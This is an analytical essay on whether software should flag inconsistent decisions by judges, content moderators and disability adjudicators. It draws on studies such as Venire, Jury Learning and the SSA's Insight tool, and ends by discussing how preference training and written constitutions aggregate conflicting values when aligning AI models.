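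The researchers first tested the idea on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They took one rating at random as the initial decision, sent some comments to a panel of up to three raters, and checked how often the result matched the majority of all five. The best method was to send comments whose initial decision conflicted with the predicted majority. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel this way achieved nearly the same consistency as sending all of them.

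Choosing the comments with the highest predicted disagreement for panel review did not improve consistency, because panels correct more decisions when one rater dissents than when the group is closely divided. If five raters split four to one, a single rater matches the majority 80% of the time, and a panel of three drawn from them always does, because it can include only one dissenter. If they split three to two, a single rater matches the majority 60% of the time and a panel only 70%.

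The second test was closer to real moderation. Paid participants applied a rule against rudeness and hostility from r/ChangeMyView, a debating community. The model learned from only 3,280 comments, each labeled by one person, and predicted disagreement with 62% accuracy, the same as the human raters. About 60% of cases had to go to a panel to get most of the benefit, and a busy team might well decide that so many extra votes were not worth the effort.

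Venire's final version includes something close to a deviation alert. If a moderator's decision conflicts with how the model predicts at least 80% of the team would decide, a pop-up recommends sending the case to a panel. A Chinese judge who gets an alert may have to justify the draft to a superior, whereas a moderator can ask peers to vote. Panel members don't see one another's votes before casting their own. The majority still overrules the minority on that case, but a team that discovers it is divided can rewrite the rule. The simulations did not test whether teams would do so.

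Six moderators from other communities tried Venire for about 20 minutes each, pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. Most started a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own judgment. One said that when unsure, they would probably follow a confident prediction without starting a panel. That would save work, but newcomers would then follow the team's past habits in the cases where they might have raised a useful doubt.

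Not every moderator wanted more agreement. In earlier interviews, one who ran a pregnancy support group said that she and the other moderator agreed "enough", and that building consensus wasn't always worth the effort. That view is reasonable for a volunteer deciding whether a comment is rude, but much harder to justify for a judge deciding on a prison term.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

Venire works with the existing team of moderators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who runs a classifier choose whose views it should reflect. Developers usually ask several people to label each comment and train the classifier on the majority's answer, which discards the minority's view.

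Jury Learning instead trains a model to predict how each person who labeled the data would rate a new comment. The user then sets the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or a certain number of conservatives. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

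Suppose members of one group would rate a comment 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, members of another would rate it 2, and a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic. A jury with nine members of the first group and three of the second gives an average of 0.875, so the comment stays up. With six of each, the average is 1.25 and the comment counts as toxic. The result changes because the user has changed how much each group's opinion counts, even though both groups' ratings are the same.

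The method predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. Among racial groups, the improvement was largest for Black raters, where the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so much of the gain came from modeling differences between people in the same group. Treating "women" or "conservatives" as having one opinion would have hidden these differences.

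Gordon and colleagues then asked content moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, and raters had disagreed more about the reversed comments than about the rest.

Some of those reversals may have had little to do with the choice of jurors. The comparison changed the prediction method as well as the jury, and the new method better predicted the original raters' average rating. Running the new method with a jury that matched the original data would have separated the two effects. The study also can't show that the reversed decisions were better, because the right answer depends on whose judgment ought to count.

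Jury Learning makes that choice visible but doesn't specify who is entitled to make it. A platform could fill the jury with people who share its owner's politics, or with racists, and the software would implement either choice. Gordon and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the jury's composition. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. This would be especially misleading because the jurors never see the comments and may not know that a model's predictions are counted as their votes.

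### Global rules and local meanings

Meta applies its Community Standards across its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, and doesn't let each country choose its own rules the way Reddit lets subreddits choose theirs. There is a good case for this, because a post can reach readers in dozens of countries at once, and it would be hard to say whose standard should apply. Local control could also mean control by a government that wants to silence its critics, or by a majority that objects to any mention of same-sex couples, as in the Lithuanian case about fairy tales.

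Moderators still have to apply the rules to words whose meanings vary by place. Meta created the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, to review its hardest content decisions, and several of the Board's cases have depended on what a word means locally. In 2021 the Board upheld the removal of a post about South African society because it used a slur with an especially hateful history in that country. The same year it restored a post in Burmese that Facebook had removed as an attack on Chinese people. The disputed word can refer to China or to Chinese people, and the Board concluded that the author was criticizing the Chinese state. In 2022 it sided with an Instagram account that had listed Arabic insults for effeminate men to reclaim them.

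The Board applied the same rule against hateful speech in the South African, Myanmar and Arabic-language cases, and asked what the words meant to the people using and reading them. The results differed for the same reason a judge might treat two thefts differently after learning more about them. This is consistency of approach, which a defender of global rules can accept completely.

Disputes are harder to settle when people in two places understand a post the same way but disagree about whether it should be allowed. Better translation can't resolve that disagreement. A subreddit's moderators can write their own rule on such a question within Reddit's policies, while a country's Facebook users must follow Meta's rules.

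A single written policy doesn't guarantee even enforcement, either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined Bluesky, a smaller social network. Among posts similar in meaning to ones the platform had moderated, human annotators judged nearly 35% to be unsafe posts that it had missed. The platform might disagree with the annotators about some of these, but a gap that large probably includes many posts that nobody at the platform reviewed.

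### Enforcement by language model

Meta has moved quickly to replace human reviewers with language models. In May 2025, the company said the models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March 2026 that Meta would soon cut back on the outside firms that supply human moderators. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that models had taken over half of all requests for human review by then or soon afterwards. Meta planned for them to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

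These figures describe work that people used to do. Gordon and colleagues noted in 2022 that older classifiers already made the vast majority of Facebook's moderation decisions, so language models are taking over much of what was left to people. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that staff will still write the policies and make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account.

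Meta says the change makes moderation more consistent without changing the rules. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That could be a large gain for people whose posts nobody at Meta could previously read. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports Meta's claim that its models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations.

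An average like that can hide a loss for small groups. Suppose reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language. A model cuts this to 8% in languages that account for 95% of posts but raises it to 20% in the rest. The overall error rate falls by 14%, to 8.6%, even though speakers of the smaller languages are twice as likely as before to suffer a mistake. Publishing error rates by language would show whether this is happening. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the Oversight Board, ask Meta to share test results showing how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They welcome the possible gains but warn that AI still handles sarcasm, humor and coded language poorly.

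Users can supply some of the missing context. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends letting them explain on appeal, for instance, that a post was satire or that it quoted an insult to condemn it. A model can use such an explanation only if it can set aside its first interpretation.

Models also seem to have trouble setting aside general standards of what is acceptable. *GMP* (2026) tested more than 20 language models on moderation rules and found that they struggled when a rule contradicted judgments they had learned in training. *VASTU* (2026) asked models to recognize comments that particular communities value. The models tended to reward visible effort and penalize profanity, even where the community didn't. This matters more to a subreddit that bans thank-you notes or welcomes swearing than to Meta, whose rules are broad and familiar.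 If such a subreddit adopted a general model, it could lose its local norms even though its written rules stayed the same.

### Checking disability decisions

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who are too disabled to work. Someone whose claim it rejects can eventually get a hearing before one of the agency's administrative law judges, then ask its Appeals Council to review the decision, and finally go to federal court.

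The outcome of a disability claim depends heavily on the judge. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, estimated that the rate at which judges granted benefits could vary by as much as 46 percentage points, even after adjusting for characteristics of the claimants, judges and hearing offices. Such adjustments can miss medical details in the files, but missing facts are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Appeals may not remove it, since Harold Krent and Scott Morris found the same kind of inconsistency among the federal court judges who review the Social Security Administration's disability decisions.

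Staff in the agency's appeals office built software called Insight that analyzes the text of written decisions and flags possible conflicts with agency policy or between parts of the same decision. For example, a judge might find that a woman can lift no more than 10 pounds, then deny her benefits because she could work as a packer lifting 40. A reader can see that this decision contradicts itself without knowing how any other judge would have ruled.

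Insight therefore needs no reference pool of similar cases for this check. It promotes consistency of approach by enforcing the agency's policies and basic logic, but it can leave the 46-point gap largely unchanged. If one judge believes a claimant's account of her back pain and another doesn't, both can write decisions that follow every policy and contain no contradiction, even though only one of them awards her benefits.

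The evidence that Insight improves decisions is encouraging but limited. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases in the appeals office. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and finished 4.7 days sooner. Appeals judges and officers sent back 12.6% of the Insight users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the other analysts' cases. But using Insight was voluntary, and careful analysts may have been more likely to choose it.

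In the hearing offices, where judges' decisions are first drafted, the agency collected too little information for the inspector general to tell whether Insight had improved quality or reduced the number of cases sent back. The offices required Insight only for decisions that fully granted benefits, though they planned to extend the requirement to denials. Until then, checking grants but not necessarily denials could discourage grants slightly, but nobody measured whether it did.

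Congress defines disability and the agency's regulations fill in the details, but the appeals staff turned those rules into Insight's flags without asking the agency's policy office to check their work. In a survey of 274 people who had used Insight, 20% said its flags were not accurate. If the appeals staff misread a policy, every hearing office would get the same wrong advice, and writers might follow it to avoid having a decision sent back. The inspector general recommended that the policy office review the flags, and the agency agreed.

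Insight also shows how a national tool can accommodate lawful local differences. When a federal appeals court interprets disability law differently from the agency, the agency follows the court's interpretation within that court's region. Two people with the same condition may therefore have different rights in different states. Insight links each case to the relevant rulings, so the person checking a decision can compare it with the law that applies in that region.

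The Social Security Administration (2024) still lists Insight in its inventory of AI systems as a source of real-time alerts for hearing and appeals staff. According to an official agency catalogue entry, Insight's data could also support predictive models. A model that predicted whether a judge would grant benefits would be a very different tool, because it could flag a sound decision just for being unusual.

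### Finding conflicts between regulations

Governments have also used AI to compare rules with one another. In 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services corrected wrong references and typing errors in its regulations after an AI-assisted review. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a wider review that would use AI tools to check state regulations for duplication and for conflicts with the statutes they are based on.

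A reference to a section that no longer exists is a mistake, and software can find thousands of such errors without judging policy. Differences between rules are harder to interpret. The federal disability program for poor children covers people under 18, while Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, provides special screening for those under 21. Software that looks for inconsistent definitions of a child could flag the two ages, but the programs have different purposes, and Congress can set a different limit for each.

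Virginia's review checks regulations against statutes written by the legislature, but officials can disagree about whether a regulation contradicts its statute. If a law requires "safe" housing and a regulation requires smoke alarms in every bedroom, one official may see the regulation as a sensible explanation of the law and another as an unauthorized addition. An AI tool that applies the second view would remove more regulations, and its designers would have influenced policy by deciding what counts as a conflict.

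### Who has the authority to differ

| Setting | Who may differ | Source of authority | Options for someone who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Judges, within the legal range | Statute and case law | Appeal |
| Subreddit | Each community's moderators | Reddit's permission and members' acceptance | Complain, leave or start another subreddit |
| Meta | The company, which chooses one set of rules | Ownership and terms of use | Appeal, sometimes to the Oversight Board, or leave |
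| Disability agency | Judges, in weighing evidence, and appeals courts, in interpreting law for their regions | Statute and regulations | Appeal within the agency, then to federal court |

The question of how widely a standard should apply arises in all four settings, but there are good reasons for the answers to differ. People can easily leave a subreddit that bans jokes and joke elsewhere, so its moderators need a much weaker reason for an unusual rule than a court needs for an unusual sentence. They should still apply the rule evenly, because a person whose joke is removed while a moderator's friend keeps joking has a fair complaint, even in a community that nobody has to join.

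A disability judge may decide whether a witness is credible but may not apply a personal theory of who deserves public money. Suppose a judge thinks people under 40 should almost never get benefits and applies this view to every claimant. The judge would be even-handed but would still be acting improperly, because Congress and the agency have already decided how age counts. A claimant can't take her claim to a different agency with a more generous policy.

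Meta is harder to classify. As a private company it may choose its rules, much as a subreddit's moderators do, but a shopkeeper whose customers all use Facebook can't easily leave. The harder it is to leave, the more Meta's choices resemble those of a public authority, and the stronger the case for explaining its decisions to users and letting them appeal to someone outside the company.

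## Can a tool flag arbitrary decisions without suppressing justified ones?

The same deviation alert can flag a judge who adds three months to a theft sentence out of fatigue and a judge who adds them under a lawful local policy. The alert does little harm if someone reviews the reasons and lets the policy-based sentence stand. The danger is that both judges change their sentences and the software's designers count both changes as improvements.

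### How alerts turn into uniformity

An alert that displays the usual sentence gives the judge a number to anchor on, as the software in Shanghai seems to have done for prosecutors. But people don't always follow such advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten sets of decisions in fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos, and found that people switched only 34% of the time when their own answer conflicted with correct advice from an AI system. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, also found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. However, people can reject advice more easily when they don't have to explain themselves to a superior.

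A penalty for departing from a recommendation can change a judge's decision even when the recommendation doesn't persuade the judge. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) show this with a mathematical model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Suppose a judge thinks that releasing a defendant who then offends is three times as bad as jailing one who would not have. The judge should release anyone whose chance of offending is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose that if the software recommended jail and the release goes wrong, the judge also faces an inquiry, which the judge considers as bad as jailing someone who would not have offended. The cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 1), or 20%. The judge would then jail a defendant with a 22% chance of offending, despite having considered the recommendation and still thinking release is right.

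In this model, the judge is penalized only for mistakes. A court that requires a written explanation for every departure burdens the judge even when the judge is right. Pressure can also be informal. One of the eight judges in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reported being asked to defer to the Public Safety Assessment, though the judge may have misunderstood the request.

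Later versions of the software can also learn from decisions that earlier versions influenced, a feedback loop described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Imagine two regions with equal numbers of theft cases, where sentences average 6 months in Region A and 9 in Region G. For each case, the software suggests a sentence one-fifth of the way from the region's average to the shared mean of 7.5. Judges follow the suggestion, and after each round the designers retrain the software on the new sentences.

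| Round | Region A | Region G | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 months | 9.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 1 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

After five rounds, two-thirds of the gap has disappeared, although no legislature or court decided to remove it. If the designers had kept using the original data, the suggestions would have stayed at 6.3 and 8.7 months and the gap at 2.4 months.

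The software's own statistics would not reveal the problem, because sentences would keep matching its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such loops self-fulfilling and notes that their effects may take time to become visible. Real judges might respond less uniformly. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) treats it as an open question when shared AI advice makes decisions converge and when it makes them more idiosyncratic.

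Designers can break the loop by training the software only on sentences that judges chose without seeing its suggestions. An old, fixed set of decisions would work, but it would go out of date as the law changed. It would be better to withhold suggestions in a random tenth of new cases and train the software on those sentences. Even these would not be entirely independent of the software, because judges would carry over habits from the cases where they saw its suggestions.

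### Reviewing decisions without a suggested answer

If seeing a number pulls judges toward the norm, software could leave it out. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 643 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates without seeing a suggested price. Some reviewed their estimates one at a time, while others saw pairs of apartments that they had ranked in the opposite order from most people.

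People who reviewed these pairs changed more of their estimates, and their final estimates were more accurate and closer to one another's. Price suggestions had a larger effect. Telling people that their ranking differed from the majority's had no significant effect, so the improvement seems to have come from the pairwise comparison itself.

A court could show a judge two of the judge's own sentences, such as nine months for stealing a phone worth 4,000 yuan and six months for one worth 6,000, and ask whether both still seem right. The judge might remember that the first thief had a record, or might see a mistake. This puts less pressure on the judge than suggesting a sentence, but someone has to choose the pairs, and choosing them by the majority's ranking still pushes judges toward the majority. Unlike apartments, sentences also have no market prices against which to check accuracy.

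McLaughlin and Spiess suggest another way to reduce the pressure: software could withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. The judge loses a little information but can then use what they learned in the courtroom without having to go against a recommendation. A deviation alert designed this way would give no warning when past sentences vary widely or similar cases are scarce.

### Comparing each decision with its own jurisdiction

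The alert that pooled decisions from two Chinese regions flagged about half of Region G's ordinary sentences. A safer design would compare each draft only with decisions from the same jurisdiction, the area whose officials have authority to set policy on the matter. Differences between jurisdictions would be reported separately, perhaps once a year, to an institution that could act on them, such as a legislature or a sentencing commission.

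A judge in Region G who drafts an ordinary nine-month sentence would then get no alert. Reviewers would still see the three-month gap between the regions, and could ask whether Region G had the authority to be stricter and a relevant reason for it. If it had neither, they could openly change the rule for the whole region instead of leaving individual judges to give way case by case.

The right jurisdiction depends on the legal question. For an Australian federal crime it is the whole country, but for a Chinese theft threshold it is a province or part of one, so lawyers would have to tell the designers which jurisdiction to use for each question. An institution must also have the power to correct what the separate review finds, as Germany's lasting regional differences show.

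### Courts with few cases

A local comparison needs enough similar past cases. Copus imagines an appeal judge who wants to know how often her court has reversed cases like the one in front of her. The rate is 16% among all civil appeals in which the plaintiff had no lawyer, but that group seems too broad. A search that matches her case on many more facts finds only six cases, four of which ended in reversal. When she drops one condition, she gets 231 cases with 21 reversals, or about 9%. Matching on more facts quickly reduces the number of comparable cases. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 types of case, so even 10,000 past decisions would supply only about ten of each type on average.

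Partial pooling is a common statistical compromise. It estimates a court's usual sentence as a weighted average of the court's own mean and the national mean. The weight on the court's own mean is:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance between courts' true averages, σ² is the variance of sentences within a court, and n is the court's number of cases. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.5 months between courts and 3 months within them. The court's sentences average 9 months, and the national average is 7.5 months.

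| Court's cases | Weight on its own average | Estimated usual sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7.8 months |
| 4 | 50% | 8.3 months |
| 16 | 80% | 8.7 months |
| 100 | 96% | 8.9 months |

The national average supplies 80% of the estimate for a court with one past case and 4% for a court with 100. This weighting makes sense if a small court's high average is due to chance. But if a small rural court and a large city court both add time under the same lawful policy, the city court's estimate will reflect most of the policy's effect, while the rural court's will leave most of it out as if it were chance. Designers could reduce this problem by pooling a small court's cases with those of other courts under the same local rules before using the national average.

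A partially pooled estimate is also much safer for choosing which decisions to review than as a target for judges. In the relearning example, the suggestions put 80% of the weight on each region's own average, the weight the formula gives for 16 cases per region per round and the standard deviations used here. If the designers recalculated the weight after each round, the shrinking gap would reduce τ² and therefore the weight on local practice. The gap would then fall below a month after three rounds instead of five, and below a day after five rounds.

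### Directing judges' attention

Statistical precedent is a scheme for choosing which rulings deserve another look. Copus tested it on civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The model learned from 16,357 cases decided between 1996 and 2010. For each of 1,890 cases from 2011 and 2012, it then estimated the share of the court's possible three-judge panels that would have decided the other way.

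Where that estimate was above 70%, 29% of published decisions had a dissent, compared with about 17% overall (Copus counts 83 dissents in 498 published decisions). The method therefore finds contested rulings better than random selection would, though a dissent doesn't prove that a ruling was wrong. Decisions with higher estimates also fared worse in later appeals and in later courts' opinions. But most of the decisions that looked doubtful drew no dissent. Copus points out that the three judges may have shared an unusual view, or a judge who disagreed may have been too busy to write a dissent. The decisions may also have been right.

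Copus proposes that courts circulate unusual rulings to judges outside the panel, publish more opinions where the estimate is near 50%, and use the estimates to choose which cases staff lawyers handle first. Courts would also keep a public list of unusual rulings in unpublished opinions, which do not bind later panels. In a trial version of the list for 2010 and 2011, one judge had taken part in 14 such rulings, while several active colleagues had taken part in only two.

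Circulating a ruling puts little burden on the panel, but the public list is meant to shame judges, so it creates the kind of personal burden that McLaughlin and Spiess warn about. A panel with a sound reason for an unusual result can stay off the list by publishing a full opinion, so the list pushes panels partly toward giving reasons and only partly toward the usual result. A panel short of time may still find it easier to reach the usual result.

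Past neglect can also distort the estimates. If judges skim appeals by people without lawyers, they will uphold some decisions that they would have reversed after a careful reading. Suppose 75% of panels would reverse a decision after a close reading, but a fifth of those panels uphold it through inattention. The recorded reversal rate will then be 60%, and the case will look less urgent than it is. Copus suggests giving a random sample of cases full attention, and supplementing the data with decisions that committees of lawyers and professors reach independently in some cases.

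### Telling ambiguity from disagreement

When reviewers differ over a case, the court still needs to know whether the cause is uncertainty or disagreement. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate the two by asking each person for a range of acceptable answers instead of a single one. If five judges all say that Bob should get between 4 and 12 months, they agree but are unsure, and a missing fact such as his criminal record might resolve their uncertainty. If two say 5 to 6 months and three say 9 to 10, they are confident but disagree, so more facts may not help.

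The method measures ambiguity by the average width of the ranges. It measures disagreement by how much the ranges overlap, after subtracting the overlap expected by chance, since wide ranges overlap more easily. Ambiguous cases get more context. Cases with high disagreement go to a small group that discusses them and writes a guideline for similar future cases. The moderation tool Venire doesn't separate disagreement from ambiguity in this way.

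Chen and Zhang tried the method on crowd workers who rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each task had only 50 items, so each figure is based on about five. Extreme scores also tend to fall when new people rate the same items, but that can't easily explain why only context significantly reduced ambiguity and only guidelines significantly reduced disagreement.

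Choosing a remedy for each case did not produce a statistically significant gain across all items. Giving everyone more context slightly increased disagreement, perhaps because people who understood a comment better discovered that they had different ideas of toxicity. Judges given fuller case files could also disagree more for the same reason.

For a court, the diagnosis may be more useful than the second remedy, a discussion that ends in one guideline. That remedy suits two judges in the same courthouse who read "carried" differently, but it suits two regions with the authority to set their own priorities much less well, because the law may allow them to disagree.

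### Blind second decisions

A court can measure disagreement directly by having a second judge decide a random sample of cases without seeing the first judge's decision or any software output. Both judges read the same file, so no one needs to define what counts as a similar case or worry about facts missing from a database.

If two judges sentence each of five cases and their sentences differ by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 months, the squared differences average 6. Half of that, 3, estimates the variance between judges on the same case, and its square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 months. A real estimate would need far more than five pairs. Sending some files to judges in another region would also measure the regional gap with real judges, which Wang and colleagues thought unrealistic. A 1% sample might make this feasible, since it would add about seven cases a year for a Shenzhen judge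 who handles 744.

Berger and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether independent decisions work better than advice. In their method, a person and an AI system decide separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. In simulations using more than 41,000 existing human decisions, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed a tiebreaker in 22 to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than advice, because people working alone often made the same mistakes as the AI.

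Those tasks had right answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous. If a court used a tiebreaker for every contested sentence, the majority's values would replace the minority's, even where the law permitted both. Blind second decisions are therefore better for measuring disagreement than for overruling the first judge. Even as measurements they are limited, because the second judge hasn't watched the defendant give evidence and knows that nobody will serve the second sentence.

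### When the local norm is prejudiced

The main objection to local baselines is that they can hide local prejudice. Suppose courts in Region G give local thieves 8 months on average and thieves from other regions 12 months for the same conduct. Outsiders make up a quarter of defendants, so the regional average is 9 months. If sentences within each group have a standard deviation of 1 month, the standard deviation for the whole region is 2 months. An alert set at two standard deviations from the average would flag sentences above 13 months or below 5, so it would miss the typical 12-month sentence for an outsider.

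Prejudice can enter a baseline even within one county. In the Texas bail study, Manchanda and colleagues found that for 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was Black was among the 15 most important variables for predicting their decisions. This doesn't prove discrimination, because race may have stood in for facts that the database lacked. But a model that learns what is normal from such a court's decisions may treat a racial difference as normal too.

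The best reply is to let local policy vary while applying the same tests for rights and discrimination everywhere. A test that compared similar locals and outsiders in Region G would find the four-month difference, whatever the region's average. If outsiders got the same 8 months as locals, Region G's average would fall from 9 months to 8. Discrimination therefore accounts for one month of the three-month gap with Region A, and a lawful policy might explain the other two.

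National pooling is much easier to defend for these tests than for sentence lengths. No court may punish people more for where they come from, so there is no local policy to protect. Pooling also lets researchers combine evidence from courts too small to study alone. Comparing groups can also expose a prejudice that every region shares, which comparing regions would miss.

These tests have the same problem with facts that judges themselves decide, such as whether a defendant is remorseful. They also require someone to decide which reasons are unacceptable in every region, and regions may disagree. The European Court of Human Rights made such a decision when it rejected Lithuania's reasons for restricting a book of fairy tales. Leaving such decisions to software designers would be hard to justify.

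### What a court trial should measure

Most of these remedies remain untested in working courts. Apparently no court has tested alerts that compare locally first or use partial pooling, or blind second decisions as a check on such alerts. Copus used old cases, and the evidence for paired reviews and Judgment Sieve comes from people who were not sentencing anyone.

A trial should assign whole courts, not individual cases, to work with or without alerts, because judges who see alerts in some cases may change how they decide the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models judges who follow recommendations more readily when recommendations appear in a larger share of their cases. If real judges behave that way, a pilot that showed alerts in a tenth of cases would underestimate the effect of showing them in every case.

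The trial would also have to record each judge's draft before any alert appeared. Reviewers who didn't know which drafts the judges later changed could then decide which of the unusual ones had a relevant reason and proper authority. Suppose they found 40 of 100 unusual drafts unjustified and 60 justified. If alerts led judges to change 30 of the unjustified drafts and 30 of the justified ones, sentences would become more uniform, but half the changes would undo justified decisions. A tool that led judges to change 25 of the unjustified drafts and only 5 of the justified ones would be much better, though it would probably reduce variation less.

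## Should AI models be aligned to a single standard of values?

A court whose alerts override local policy can narrow the comparison to judges who work under the same rules. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can't narrow its users this way. The same model may advise a shopkeeper in Texas, a student in Jakarta and a nurse in Munich, who may disagree about what a good answer is. Aligning a model means training it to behave as people want, so the developer has to decide whose wishes count and what to do when they conflict.

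### How training can turn a split into one answer

Developers usually start by showing raters two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the AI model to write answers that score highly. Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley-Terry formula, according to Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

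P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Suppose the question is whether a first-time phone thief should go to prison. Answer A is yes, answer B is no, and 60% of raters prefer A. The formula fits these ratings when e^(r_A − r_B) equals 60/40, so the gap between the scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A model trained only to maximize its score will give answer A every time, because A scores higher, however small the gap.

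In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model answers yes and no equally often, the odds of a yes become 1.5^(1/β). With a weight of 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model answers yes about 98% of the time.

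| Raters who prefer A | Gap in scores | Share of A, penalty weight 1 | Share of A, penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

A weight of 1 would reproduce the raters' split exactly, but nothing in the method favors that weight, and a lower weight lets the model score higher.

The scores also don't show why the raters split. The gap is 0.41 whether 60% of them firmly want prison and 40% firmly oppose it, or all of them are torn and each chooses prison six times out of ten. A single choice between two answers can't distinguish these cases, but Chen and Zhang's method could, because it asks for a range of answers.

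Real raters often have a third option, an answer that sets out both sides. If most of them prefer it to the answer they disagree with, training may favor it, so preference training doesn't necessarily produce a model that takes the majority's side. The model will still tend to handle the question the same way for everyone, including people who wanted a straight answer.

Another problem arises when developers combine several values into one score by rating an answer on each value and adding up the ratings with fixed weights. Bao and colleagues point out that this method can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose one answer scores 10 for mercy and 0 for public security, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme answers will always get at least 5, while the compromise gets 4. Yet a person who cared about both values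 might well choose the compromise, since it is the only answer that gives up neither.

Averaging people's values can also produce a standard that nobody holds. Bao and colleagues cite research that found that ChatGPT's mix of cultural values matched no real population.

### Why a written constitution still needs interpretation

A developer can instead write the standard down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic uses Claude to generate training data from the constitution, such as conversations where it might apply and rankings of possible responses. A written standard has an advantage over a reward model built from ratings because anyone can read it and object to a particular sentence.

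An AI model given a constitution still has to interpret its words. Suppose the constitution calls for the fairer answer, and someone asks how a phone thief should be sentenced. Fairness might mean the same sentence that other thieves got, a lighter one if the thief was less to blame, or enough punishment to satisfy the victim. A second principle explaining "fair" would also contain vague words. Hart made the same point about rules for interpreting statutes, which are themselves general rules that need interpreting.

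*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on little more than the principle of doing what is good for humanity. It worked better than one might expect from such a vague instruction. But the researchers acknowledged that this approach leaves the AI system to interpret "good for humanity", and that its interpretation will reflect a culture and probably vary by language and era. Two companies could train models on the same sentence and get different standards, much as existing models give different advice about breaking a contract.

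Caputo's remedy is to add decided cases. A language model would generate situations that test a principle members of the public had chosen. People would decide these cases and give reasons, and their decisions would then guide the AI model. Some cases would involve several principles. If people who started from different principles reached the same result, the model could follow that result without anyone settling which principle was right. Caputo takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements".

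Suppose one person values mercy, another wants to keep prisons from filling up, and both would give a first-time phone thief a community sentence. An AI model can recommend that sentence to the next person who asks about such a case. Their agreement is a much weaker guide if the next thief has stolen four phones, because the two reasons now support different sentences.

Someone also has to decide which later cases are similar, and Sunstein concedes that reasoning by analogy can't by itself provide a test for this. A designer can change one fact at a time, such as a user's age, and see which changes alter people's decisions. In existing work on alignment by cases, experts chose which facts to vary, and Caputo objects that this excludes everyone who would have chosen different facts.

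### Is a model like a judge?

The proposal rests on Caputo's broader comparison between judges and AI models. In this account, a judge extends the pattern of past decisions to a new case, and a model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt. In both cases, several answers can fit those patterns equally well. Dworkin's ideal judge then chooses the answer that shows the law in its best moral light, which Caputo likens to the stage of training that uses a constitution's principles to select among possible responses. The comparison is looser for the first stage of training, because Dworkin's judge rejects any reading of the precedents that states no principle of justice, whereas developers train a new model on almost all the text they can get.

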